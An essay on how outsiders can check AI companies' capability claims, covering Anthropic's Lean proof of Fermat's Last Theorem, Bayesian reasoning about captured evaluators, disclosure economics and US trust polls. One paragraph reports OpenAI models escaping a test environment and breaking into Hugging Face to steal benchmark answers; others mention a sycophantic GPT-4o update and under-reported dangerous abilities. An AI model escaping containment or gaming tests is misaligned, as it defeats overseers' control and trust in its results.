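# Can AI companies earn public trust through open demonstrations and independent verification of what their systems can do?

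## What AI companies claim and how outsiders can check it

The companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also produce most of the evidence about what those models can do. They test each model before release, decide which results to publish, and then sell access to it. Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, described this conflict of interest in Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, saying that the companies "both do the homework and grade the homework". Anthropic itself called for outside testing in *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024), because a company's own tests rest on "self-governance decisions made by single, private sector actors". Other proposals include public demonstrations, audits, and evidence that anyone can check at home. Even if such measures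 made the companies' claims believable, people might well still not trust the companies.

### One claim and five kinds of evidence

On 4 September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had written the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s, and Claude translated the existing proof into Lean, a formal language in which a program can verify every step. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude worked "largely autonomously" for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of Lean, with 29,500 intermediate theorems.

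This is a capability claim, a statement that an AI system can do a given task at a given success rate under stated conditions. Here the task is unusually clear and the conditions are less clear. The success rate is missing, because readers can't tell from one finished proof how often the same effort would fail. Labs more often state a capability as a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Such a score at least provides a success rate.

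Five forms of evidence can stand behind a claim like this one.

| Form of evidence | Who chooses the task | Who runs it | Who sees the failures | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company statement | The company | The company | The company | The company |
| Demonstration | The company; at an open house, visitors too | The company, or visitors on its systems | The audience, for that session only | The company and anyone present |
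| External evaluation | The tester, sometimes with the company | Usually the tester | The tester | The tester, though the company may have a say if it gave special access |
| Audit | The auditor, within an agreed scope | The auditor, working from the company's records, systems and staff | The auditor, as far as its access reaches | The auditor or the company, often in summary |
| Result that anyone can check | The company | The company; outsiders repeat only the check | The company | The company, then anyone who checks |

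Anthropic's announcement belongs in the first row, as do launch posts, which tend to bundle many claims together. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that the new models had designed three working electronic devices, solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, and formalised Fermat again, this time in 30 hours. The longest company statement is usually the system card, a report published with a model that describes the lab's tests and their results. The contents list of *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the card for those models, runs from biological threats and cyberattacks to the safety of agents, which are systems that act on a user's behalf. Labs sometimes publish the card late or not at all. Transformer reported that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing safety results, and that OpenAI issued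 no card for GPT-4.1.

A demonstration shows the system at work before an audience, live or recorded. Eleven days of theorem proving is too long to watch, so a lab would have to pick a smaller theorem or show a shortened recording, and either way the company would be choosing what people see. The audience at a live demonstration learns of any failure that happens there, but doesn't see the rehearsals. An open house, where outsiders visit a lab and try its systems themselves, gives the company somewhat less control, because a visiting number theorist can bring a lemma of her own.

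External evaluation means a test that people outside the company design or run. The most obvious test is to give the same model the same task again, which is hard for the Fermat proof. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI) reported in *姚班校友主导，Claude攻克费马大定理首个完整形式化证明* that Anthropic had used an internal research model, about as capable as Claude Fable 5.1, and that the project consumed about six billion output tokens, the small units in which a model writes text. At $40 per million tokens, the list price Anthropic later set for Fable 5.2, the output would cost about $240,000 and the text the agents had to read would add to that, so few outsiders will pay to repeat a single success.

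Outsiders mostly run cheaper tests of their own choosing. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives the model a score of 65 on the firm's Intelligence Index, first of 74 models and well above the median of 40, at a cost of $26.54 per task. This is useful evidence that does not rely on Anthropic's word, but the index does not test the launch post's claim that the model designed three working devices. A high score makes that claim more plausible without confirming it.

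*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that its information is accurate or that it meets a standard. An audit can include both verification, which confirms whether one specific claim is true, and evaluation, which measures the properties of a system or company. The paper proposes four levels of assurance for safety and security claims, but the method would also suit the Fermat claim. An auditor with the project's logs could count the human interventions in work said to have been done "largely autonomously", and might also find out how many earlier attempts failed.

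Anthropic put its whole proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a public repository, *fermats-last-theorem*, so outsiders can check the central part of its claim without an auditor. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, compiled the code and ran a separate program to check whether the theorem proved was the one intended. "It checks out", he wrote in Xena's *FLT* (2026). Buzzard holds a £1 million grant to formalise a proof of the same theorem over five years, so he had no obvious reason to be generous. The check was demanding, since the code takes nearly 20 times as long to compile as Lean's entire mathematics library on a machine with 96 cores, and Anthropic gave him access to a computer with 500 gigabytes of memory. For *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (2026), Asher then used AI agents to compare selected parts of the code with the papers behind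 it. Some intermediate results were narrower than the published ones or used different definitions, but none of the differences he investigated established a mathematical error.

The theorem is proved in Lean, so no one has to take Anthropic's word for it. But compiling the proof can't confirm the 11 days, the agents' autonomy, or the cost. Buzzard wonders in his post whether Anthropic spent more than his £1 million. 量子位 described early agents that lost track of the project as it grew, and whose surviving code makes up about 7% of the finished work, excluding boilerplate, but that account comes from Anthropic. A result that anyone can check is the strongest evidence in the table about the product but close to the weakest about the process, because the company still picks the task and is the only one that sees the failures.

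### Who does the checking

Several kinds of organisation do this work. The non-profit METR measures how long and difficult a task AI agents can finish on their own. Epoch AI, also a non-profit, tracks the progress of the field and runs benchmarks on new models. Artificial Analysis, a commercial tester, compares models by ability, speed and price. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, test some models before release. Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that developers then fixed.

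Firms from related fields are moving into AI auditing. For example, the cybersecurity assessment company Schellman now sells accredited AI assurance. In *Schellman CEO*, its chief executive, Desai (2026), asks who audits the AI auditors. The question is fair, though her business gains from strict accreditation. Demand for AI auditors should grow quickly, since six companies have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

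Outside checks and company statements often appear in the same document. For example, the system card for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic edits, contains a METR report on the model's capabilities. This doesn't necessarily make the findings wrong, but Brundage and colleagues point out that when an assessment depends on non-public information, the developer can substantially influence its timing, scope and publication.

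### Believing a claim and trusting a company

Even if all this checking works, it may not earn a company every kind of trust, because the word covers three attitudes. A person can believe a particular claim, for instance that Claude wrote a valid proof. She can think the company is honest, and so believe Anthropic when it reports that the work lasted 11 days. And she can accept what the company does, including what it builds and how it treats the people affected. Credibility is how far a claim deserves belief, given who makes it and what supports it, so it concerns the first attitude and draws on the second. Public trust is the public's willingness to rely on a company, which also requires some of the third.

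People can believe a company's claim without trusting the company. Buzzard's check gives a reason to believe in the proof whatever one thinks of Anthropic's honesty. An honest company can also be mistaken. OpenAI's own testing, for example, failed to catch an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar distinction. It proposes that labs make "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that evidence can show to be more or less likely. It treats such claims as only one part of trustworthy development, since a developer's values matter too.

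In June 2026 a group of mathematicians published the Leiden Declaration, in which they told policymakers "Don't believe the hype" and wrote that the technology industry has "a strong commercial incentive" to overstate what its products can do, as quoted by The Next Web. On 11 September, a week after the Fermat announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, issued their own declaration (Howlett, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, *Scientific American*). By then doubt about capability had gone, and the medallists began by acknowledging that language models now solve important open problems in several fields, according to the Chinese business outlet 第一财经 (Yicai), in *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026). They then called the companies' push to solve such problems as a benchmark "detrimental to the science of mathematics", as quoted by Cornelißen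 (2026) in *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen*. They argued that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding, and objected to hurried announcements that leave no time for a proper write-up or for crediting earlier authors. Peter Scholze, one of the medallists, had also endorsed the Leiden Declaration.

The fall in acceptance is visible in the sharper tone, but two declarations can't measure it, and the June signatories were already wary of the industry. Some mathematicians also disagreed with the objections. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) reported more than 7,000 signatures a week later, but it also carried a reply from Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, who thought the objections would "not age well", and linked to an essay by Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, on why he had not signed. Labs that hope to win trust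 by proving what their systems can do would still not answer these critics with more proof, because the critics object to the race itself and each further solved problem continues it.

### Different audiences

Mathematicians can at least judge the product for themselves. Other audiences have different needs, and evidence that convinces one group may never reach another.

Specialists want the code, the data and the exact conditions, and they know what a result leaves open. Buzzard, for example, could tell his readers that the Fermat proof shows almost nothing new about the theorem but a good deal about how fast machines can now formalise mathematics. Officials worry about a narrower set of abilities, such as helping with weapons or cyberattacks. Because some of the relevant knowledge is classified, only certain governments can test for it properly, as Anthropic noted in 2024.

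Customers care whether the model will do their work at an acceptable price. A large firm can run its own trial, but a small one has to rely on someone else's assessment, as do investors and insurers with money at stake in these products. Brundage and colleagues expect a shared audit to spare such buyers from each investigating the lab alone.

The general public is in the weakest position to check AI companies' claims, because most people will never compile a proof or read a system card. They hear about the claims through the news, and according to *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (Harris, 2026), mathematicians worry that mass media uncritically repeat claims that industry publicity has amplified. Brundage and colleagues (2020) drew a comparison with flying, where passengers trust an aircraft manufacturer because of the technologies, laws and institutions surrounding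 aviation, few of which they could describe, rather than because of the company's publicity about safety. If that is right, the public will judge evidence about AI mainly by the reputation of whoever checked it.

### Why a lab may want belief, and why it may not

AI labs have a commercial reason to want their claims believed, because customers and investors are paying for capability. A lab may also want officials to take its warnings seriously. Anthropic and OpenAI have both cautioned that their models were "on the cusp" of helping non-experts make biological weapons, and a government that dismisses every statement from a lab as marketing will dismiss that warning too.

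But for some abilities, a lab has reason to prefer that outsiders underestimate it. Anthropic said in 2024 that if it found that a model could speed up the creation of bioweapons or carry out complex cyberattacks, it would remove the ability from widely available versions or restrict it to customers whose identity it had checked, and would make sure that the relevant government agencies knew. Each of these steps costs money or invites scrutiny, which a lab can avoid by testing half-heartedly for such abilities or reporting them vaguely. Wildeford's argument for disclosure in Transformer addressed this temptation, warning that companies might "pretend their models are safer and more reliable than they are".

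Whether a company's claim is likely to be too high or too low therefore depends on the ability. Claims about coding or mathematics will tend to overstate what a model can do, while claims about dangerous skills may understate it, and a checker who guards only against exaggeration will miss the understatement. Such errors don't require bad faith. When OpenAI published its biological-risk tests for o1-preview, an earlier model, one independent analyst concluded that the multiple-choice questions were too indirect to show whether the model met OpenAI's own definition of high risk, and doubted that OpenAI could tell.

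## When a doubter should believe evidence from an interested company

A company with a motive to exaggerate may still be telling the truth, so a doubter needs some way to decide how far its evidence should move her. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, offers one. It is simplest to state in odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

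odds after the evidence = odds before it × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the claim is false)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Evidence with a ratio above 1 supports the claim. If the ratio is 1, the evidence should not change the doubter's belief, however impressive it looks. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) used the same ratio in a theory of what sellers tell buyers. He counted a report about a product as neutral if it was equally likely whatever the product's quality.

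### A suspect evaluator, in numbers

Suppose a lab announces that its model finishes a certain kind of software task 80% of the time. A doubter gives this claim a probability of 0.30, or odds of 3 to 7. She thinks the lab would make the announcement with probability 0.95 if the claim were true and 0.60 if it were false. The likelihood ratio is about 1.6, so the announcement raises her probability only a little, from 0.30 to 0.40.

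Suppose the doubter ignores the announcement and relies on an outside evaluator's test of the model. Even an honest evaluator makes mistakes, so suppose it confirms a true claim with probability 0.90 and a false one with probability 0.10. The ratio of those probabilities is 9, so a single confirmation raises the doubter's belief in the claim from 0.30 to 0.79.

But the doubter may suspect capture, meaning that the evaluator's findings favour the company it checks. Suppose she puts the chance of capture at 50% and assumes that a captured evaluator confirms a claim with probability 0.95, whether it is true or false. The overall probability of a confirmation is then the average of the honest and captured cases, which is 0.925 for a true claim and 0.525 for a false one. A confirmation raises her belief in the claim to only 0.43, hardly more than the lab's own word did.

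| Evidence | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company asserts the claim | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.6 | 0.40 |
| An honest evaluator confirms it | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9.0 | 0.79 |
| An evaluator with a 50% chance of capture confirms it | 0.925 | 0.525 | 1.8 | 0.43 |
| The same evaluator fails to confirm it | 0.075 | 0.475 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
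| Two such evaluators confirm it, capture independent | 0.856 | 0.276 | 3.1 | 0.57 |
| Two such evaluators confirm it, captured together or not at all | 0.856 | 0.456 | 1.9 | 0.45 |

If the suspect evaluator refuses to confirm the claim, the doubter's belief in it should still fall to 0.06. Captured evaluators almost never refuse, so a refusal nearly always comes from an honest one. The doubter should also update her estimate of the probability that the evaluator is captured, raising it from 0.50 to 0.74 after a confirmation or lowering it to 0.07 after a refusal.

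A second confirmation helps if the capture of one evaluator doesn't make the capture of the other more likely. The doubter's belief then rises to 0.57, and four such evaluators would raise it about as much as one the doubter knew to be honest. If the same funder pays both evaluators, so that they are captured together or not at all, the second confirmation adds almost nothing. A third from that funder's evaluators would slightly lower belief, because three honest evaluators agree a little less often than three captured ones.

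Philosophers of science discuss this as the variety-of-evidence thesis, which holds that varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly than repetitive evidence. Bovens and Hartmann challenged it with a Bayesian model in which an unreliable source gives random answers. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, showed that the thesis does hold when unreliable sources are systematically biased, as the captured evaluator is. But he also found that between full dependence and full independence, a little more independence does not always strengthen confirmation.

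A doubter can use this debate's definition of variety, which is that sources should not share reasons for being unreliable. Claveau's example is a pair of experiments on whether neutrinos could travel faster than light. Both used the same beam from CERN, the European physics laboratory, so they shared that possible source of error, but each had its own detector. Two AI evaluators also share a possible source of error if they have the same funder but use different tests, or if they have separate funders but both run a benchmark whose answers have leaked. A doubter who counts reports will overrate such pairs, and should count possible sources of error instead.

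All the inputs above are illustrative. A doubter who put the risk of capture at 10% would reach 0.68 after one confirmation, which is higher than a doubter who put it at 50% would reach after confirmations from two independent evaluators. A lab that wants to be believed may therefore gain more by removing grounds for suspicion about one evaluator than by hiring another.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

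The example's 0.60 chance that a lab would make a false claim depends on what the lab stands to gain and lose. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that people can make without expense or penalty. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains when such statements are believable, using the example of Sally, who is applying to a firm called Rayco. Rayco has a demanding job and an undemanding one, and wants to match the job to her ability, which only she knows. If Sally would be miserable in the wrong job, she has reason to describe her ability truthfully, and Rayco can believe her. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it regardless of her ability, she will claim high ability either way, so Rayco learns nothing from her claim.

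In a middle case, Sally wants Rayco to think she is somewhat more capable than she is, but not so capable that she ends up in a job she can't do. A vague claim from her can then be credible when a precise one can't, and the more her interests diverge from Rayco's, the vaguer her claim must be to be credible.

A lab raising money from investors is like Sally when she wants the better-paid job regardless of her ability. A lab selling to a customer who can cancel next month if the model disappoints is closer to the middle case, where interests partly align. The same claim about a model is therefore more credible in a contract negotiation than in a pitch to shareholders. Farrell and Rabin also note that people lie less, and question each other less, than game theory predicts.

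A costly signal can succeed where talk fails, but only if it costs more for those who lack the quality in question. The economist Michael Spence's original example was education. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2009), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, write its cost as m/s, where m is the amount of education and s is the worker's ability, so the same diploma costs half as much for a worker who is twice as able. A lavish launch event fails this test because a lab with a weak model can rent the same hall. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem passes fairly well because a lab with no capable model would have needed years of specialist labour to produce such a proof. Refunds for failed tasks would also work, since they are expensive only for a lab whose model often fails.

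### What silence means

Labs also choose what to leave out. Milgrom analysed a salesman who may conceal any of the data about his product but may not misreport it, perhaps because the buyer can verify it. Sanford Grossman published essentially the same argument in 1981. Suppose four labs have models that succeed on 80, 60, 40 and 20% of tasks, and a buyer assumes that any lab that doesn't publish its score is average, at 50%. The labs at 80 and 60 do better by publishing. The two silent labs now average 30%, so the lab at 40 publishes too, and the buyer can infer that the remaining lab is at 20%, the lowest score of the four. Economists call this unraveling. In equilibrium, Milgrom's buyer assumes the worst about anything missing, and the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

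If this worked for AI, a doubter could read each missing benchmark as a failure, labs would publish everything to avoid that, and nobody would need auditors to uncover bad results. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists the assumptions behind the result, and most of them don't hold for AI companies. Quality has to lie on a single well-defined scale, but a model can be excellent at coding and poor at reading long documents. Sellers must know their own quality, but a lab may not have run a given test. Disclosure must be free, and buyers have to notice what is missing and draw the right conclusion. Milgrom pointed out that the buyer in his model can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", but no outsider can verify that about a lab without seeing its records.

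In ordinary markets, the process often stalls. Dranove and Jin describe a study of salad dressing by Alan Mathios, who found that many producers of fattier dressings left the fat content off the label until US law required it. The fattiest dressings then lost sales, so customers had evidently not been assuming the worst. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, found the same weakness in a laboratory game. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of what was withheld, at least until they had repeated feedback. If AI's audience behaves the same way, a doubter who treats missing results as a bad sign is correcting a common error. Her inference is safest when the lab has clearly run the test, for example when it reported a benchmark for its last model but not for the new one.

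Selective reporting also weakens the evidence that does appear. In a second version of Milgrom's game, the buyer can absorb only a few results, so the salesman shows the best ones and the buyer assumes that every hidden result is no better than the worst one shown. The buyer can reason this way only if he knows how many results exist. Suppose a lab hires five honest evaluators like those in the worked example but publishes only a favourable report. The probability that at least one of the five will confirm a false claim is 0.41, and a true claim is almost certain to get a confirmation. A doubter who knows that the lab hired five, and sees only that one confirmed, should raise the probability that the claim is true from 0.30 to 0.51, instead of to 0.79. Dranove and Jin report theoretical work on credit ratings that likewise finds that when sellers can shop for ratings and choose which to disclose,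 the published ratings are biased even if each agency's estimate is not.

Forcing companies to publish everything they find can discourage them from investigating risks. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that studies side effects less because it would have to disclose the results. An AI lab under such a rule could run fewer tests for dangerous abilities.

### Choosing the test

Even a company that hides nothing can influence the result by designing the test. Kamenica and Gentzkow imagine a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants the right verdict. Both start out believing there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses the investigation but must by law report the full outcome. If the investigation always found the truth, the judge would convict 30% of defendants.

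He does better with a weaker investigation, one that incriminates every guilty defendant and also three in seven of the innocent. It incriminates 60% of all defendants, and half of those it incriminates are guilty. The judge convicts everyone it incriminates, even though she knows exactly how and why he designed it. Her verdicts are right 70% of the time, no more often than if she had seen no evidence and acquitted everyone.

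If a lab takes the prosecutor's place and a customer the judge's, the lab wants a benchmark that every capable model passes and many weaker ones pass too, such as short coding puzzles instead of week-long projects. The lab can publish every score truthfully and still sell twice as much as it would with a perfect test, while the customer chooses no better than without the test. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention public taste tests against a rival product as a case where the audience sees the outcome directly, as it also does in live AI demonstrations. The theory assumes that the lab can design any test it likes, so the lab loses much of its advantage when an outsider sets the questions, or at least keeps them secret from the lab.

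### An early proposal: verifiable claims

In April 2020, Brundage and colleagues published a paper proposing that labs make "verifiable claims", ones that evidence can support or undermine. The paper grew out of a workshop held a year earlier. They warned that people who could not check developers' claims were at risk from "potentially ambiguous, misleading, or false" ones, and gave ten recommendations for making claims easier to check.

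Some recommendations concerned institutions, such as outside audits, rewards for people who find flaws, and shared records of incidents. Others concerned software, such as audit trails that record how developers built and used a system. The hardware proposals bear more directly on capability. One was for a lab to account in great detail for the computing power used in a single project. A record like that would show how much the Fermat proof used. Another was for governments to pay for computing power at universities, so that academics could check industry's claims, including by reproducing results.

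The paper focused on safety, security, fairness and privacy, which was a reasonable priority in 2020, and said little about whether a model was as capable as its maker claimed. It acknowledged that "not all important claims admit verification", and that governments and standards bodies would still have to align developers' incentives with the public interest.

### The doubters' arguments

A lab gains when customers and investors overrate its models, so it has a reason to announce a breakthrough even when it doesn't have one. The announcement would carry no information only if the lab were just as likely to make it when it was false, and that seems too strong an assumption for products that customers can try within days. Still, a likelihood ratio of 1.6 is weak evidence, so a doubter who ignores a launch post makes only a small mistake. She would make a larger one by applying the same discount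 to evidence that doesn't depend on the lab's word, such as the Fermat proof.

Other doubters argue that the labs have exaggerated before and are probably doing it again. Even people who worry that the public underrates AI often agree that labs have exaggerated, and some of them think a lab that stopped would lose staff and investors to its rivals. In the worked example, a bad record might raise the probability of a false announcement from 0.60 to 0.85, and the lab's announcement would then raise a doubter's belief only from 0.30 to 0.32. However, a fair record also includes the claims that held up, and a doubter who counts only the embarrassing ones is also being selective. The kind of exaggeration matters too. If a lab habitually describes its test conditions vaguely, people have a reason to look up the conditions, but not to think the lab forges results.

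The argument about evaluators is harder to answer. They may take the labs' money, hire the labs' former staff or share the labs' outlook, and then their agreement adds little. In their review, Dranove and Jin found no reliable solution in the theory of certification. Companies that issue bonds choose and pay the agencies that rate them, which may tempt an agency to be generous. Competition among certifiers can make matters worse, because sellers can shop around for a better rating. Reputation is not a reliable safeguard either, since a certifier may build up a record of accuracy and then exploit it. A certifier that works without the seller's consent and sells its ratings to buyers has less reason to please the seller, but may struggle to earn enough to operate. The review also cites evidence that websites certified by a company called TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy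 as sites without its certificate.

A doubter can still investigate capture, beginning with who pays each evaluator. Dranove and Jin mention garages that test car emissions and pass failing cars to attract business, and local authorities that respond by testing the inspectors anonymously. Someone could test an AI evaluator similarly by giving it a weak model under a false description. If the evaluator rejected the planted claim, the doubter's estimate of the probability of capture would fall from 0.50 to 0.05, and the evaluator's next confirmation of a company's claim would raise her confidence in that claim from 0.30 to 0.73 instead of 0.43. An evaluator that has published findings unwelcome to the company paying it has already supplied similar evidence. A shared outlook is a subtler problem. People who join an evaluator because they expect AI to become very powerful may choose tests that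 suit that expectation or read too much into a good score, but they are much less likely to mark a failed task as a success.

The last of the common arguments is that even a company's apparent admissions of danger also work as advertising, because calling a model dangerous makes it sound powerful, and powerful models sell. Critics made this argument in June 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic sharpened their warnings about AI systems that could design their own successors. According to The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*, both companies had just announced preliminary filings for stock market listings. Gary Marcus, an academic critic of AI hype, said that their talk of a possible slowdown "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing". David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to obtain regulation that would sideline its competitors.

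Either motive would make the warnings less informative. But labs also have reason to play down dangerous abilities, so it is hard to tell whether they overstate or understate the danger on balance. A better guide is whether the lab gives anything up by issuing the warning. Anthropic proposed a worldwide pause on condition that no competitor exploited it. The Star described that condition as widely seen as nearly impossible to meet soon, so the offer committed Anthropic to little. Anthropic's guidelines, as revised that February, separate what the company will unilaterally refuse to do from what it thinks the whole industry should avoid but won't commit to avoiding alone. A doubter can reasonably give more weight to the unilateral list.

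In July 2026 some people extended the argument to a security failure. OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a benchmark. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* quoted a user of the social network Bluesky who called the affair "basically a marketing pitch for their models". The columnist, who disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, replied that OpenAI had failed to notice the attack for days and that law enforcement had become involved. He took more seriously the idea that OpenAI might present a real failure as proof of its models' ability, but doubted that the benefit outweighed the damage. He is right that the attack was not a stunt. Hugging Face gave its own account of defending itself, and a hosting company has little to gain from advertising a break-in. The suspicion that OpenAI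 used a real failure for publicity is consistent with everything that happened, but anyone who holds it already accepts that the models carried out the attack.

### Discounting and denial

*Capabilities Denial*, a post on the forum LessWrong written largely by the AI model GPT-4, defines the term as claiming that AI systems are much less powerful than they actually are. This definition is awkward because it assumes that everyone knows how powerful the systems are, and it counts anyone who honestly underestimates them as a denier. It is more useful to ask how a person responds to evidence.

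Under Bayes' rule, as Kamenica and Gentzkow note, a rational person's expected belief after seeing evidence must equal her belief before it. In the worked example, the doubter starts with a belief of 0.30 and the evaluator has a 50% chance of capture. The evaluator will confirm the claim with probability 0.645, raising her belief to 0.43, or fail to confirm it with probability 0.355, lowering her belief to 0.06. The weighted average is still 0.30. She can therefore give a failure much more weight than a success, but she can't count a failure against the claim while giving a success no weight at all. If she is certain of capture and thinks the evaluator's answer is unrelated to the truth, she has to ignore its bad reports as well. A critic who cites an evaluator's unfavourable findings about a lab is therefore also accepting that the evaluator's favourable findings count for something.

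No evidence can persuade a person whose probability for the claim is exactly zero, because no likelihood ratio can raise odds of zero. Few people would admit to that, but it is easier to detect if they say before a test which result would change their minds. A doubter who names a held-out test, or a proof she can check herself, is discounting the company's evidence rather than denying the claim. If she finds a new reason to dismiss each result, she is probably not weighing the evidence. Accepting a result and then raising a different objection is not a sign of denial, though. The Fields medallists who condemned the race to solve famous problems had accepted that the models could solve them.

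In 2025 contributors to LessWrong debated whether denial of AI's abilities might spread as climate change denial has. Pessimists argued that dislike of AI would turn into disbelief, because people who hate something want it to be bad in every way, and because achievements like predicting the shape of proteins mean little without background knowledge. With each new ability, people would shift their disbelief to whatever machines still couldn't do. As a sign of this, the pessimists pointed to people online who dismissed real footage of Chinese humanoid robots as AI-generated. They considered this weak evidence, since some robot footage really is computer-generated and no one had found a poll on the subject. It may be even weaker than they thought, because as video gets easier to fake, footage of a robot doing a trick becomes almost as likely when the robot can't do it as when it can, and doubting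 the footage is then correct.

Their critics thought the fear overblown. Some expected people to change their minds once they stopped seeing AI make obvious blunders. One suggested that, to outsiders, the forum's own members looked like a small group producing evidence for a fringe belief. The rule about expected belief does apply to the members too, and a believer who explains away every failed test as bad prompting breaks it just as a denier does. Another contributor, who often argued with sceptical friends, reported that the only thing that had occasionally worked was giving them a coding agent to use themselves.

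## Surveys of whom the public trusts to test AI

Most people will never look into who pays an evaluator, so they trust a test result about as much as they trust the evaluator's name. Pollsters have roughly measured that trust, mostly in the United States and mostly with questions about safety.

### Support for testing

In June 2026 the polling firm Verasight asked 1,690 US adults whether companies should have to let "independent, third-party evaluators" review their most powerful AI systems before deployment. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) reports that 89% said yes, and just as many wanted companies to publish their safety test results. Support for independent review was similar across parties, at 91% among Democrats and 87% among Republicans, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026).

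Verasight's respondents had to support or oppose the idea and couldn't say they were unsure. A week earlier, the AI Policy Institute, a research and polling group, had asked 1,007 likely voters a similar question and let them say they were unsure. In the institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 71% supported mandatory safety testing before release and 13% opposed it. The institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% for national-security testing by the federal government to 78% for mandatory standards when the only alternative offered was no regulation. The wording can evidently change support by nearly 20 points, but a majority supported oversight in every version.

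Testing gets less support when people have to choose among several remedies. Anthropic (2026) commissioned the pollster YouGov to survey 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025, and asked them to pick the three measures that would best ensure AI benefits humanity. Legal liability for harm came first (47%), followed by putting safety before growth (44%). Only 29% chose independent watchdogs with real power. People seem to like the idea of outside checks but not to see them as the most urgent measure.

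### Experts, companies and government

In a 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness in technology, Gallup asked who should carry out AI safety tests. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 72% said independent experts, 48% the government and 37% each company. The shares add up to well over 100%, so many people wanted more than one tester, and some would accept a company's own tests alongside someone else's.

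Two other polls asked about trust. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI, held 2,036 interviews in August and September 2025 for *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025). Morning Consult polled 1,501 adults in May 2026 for the Washington AI Network, a forum on AI, which published the results in *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026).

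| Poll | What people judged | Independent experts | Government | AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall (Gallup), 2025 | Who should run safety tests | 72% | 48% | 37% |
| Fathom, Aug–Sept 2025 | Trust to ensure "proper guardrails" | 56% | 42% (federal agencies) | 50% |
| Anthropic, Nov–Dec 2025 | Trust to make decisions about how AI is developed and used | 43% | 20% (federal) | 15% |
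| Washington AI Network, May 2026 | Trust to make decisions about AI | 54% (scientists) | 36% (Congress) | 13% (chief executives, "a lot" only) |
| Verasight, June 2026 | Whom they trust more to determine whether a model is safe | Not offered | 30% | 14% (Anthropic) |

Independent experts were the most trusted group in every poll that listed them as an answer. Trust in companies varies so much between polls that a lab and its critics could each cite an accurate figure. Fathom's 50% is the most favorable to companies, but 30 of those 50 points come from people who trust them only "some", and Fathom asked about setting guardrails, which is a narrower job than deciding how the technology develops. Of these pollsters, only Fathom found more trust in companies than in the federal government.

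Verasight asked its question about judging safety during a public dispute between Anthropic and the US government over a new model. The only parties it offered as answers were those two, and 56% of respondents said they weren't familiar enough with the dispute to have an opinion. The rest chose the government over Anthropic by about two to one. Among Republicans, the margin was 38% to 9%. This result is a poor guide to whom people would want to test AI, because the question left out the answer that wins in other surveys and many respondents may have been taking sides in the dispute.

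The same survey asked about the motives behind the rules that AI companies propose for their own industry. A plurality, 43%, said the proposals mainly benefit the companies, while 9% said they mainly protect the public and 15% said the two motives are equal. A third were unsure.

Broader questions about companies get similar answers. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), based on a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, reports that 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on a survey with Bentley University, 27% trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year before. Gallup's question covers any business that uses AI, including banks and supermarkets,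 so it is weaker evidence about trust in AI labs than people who quote it tend to assume.

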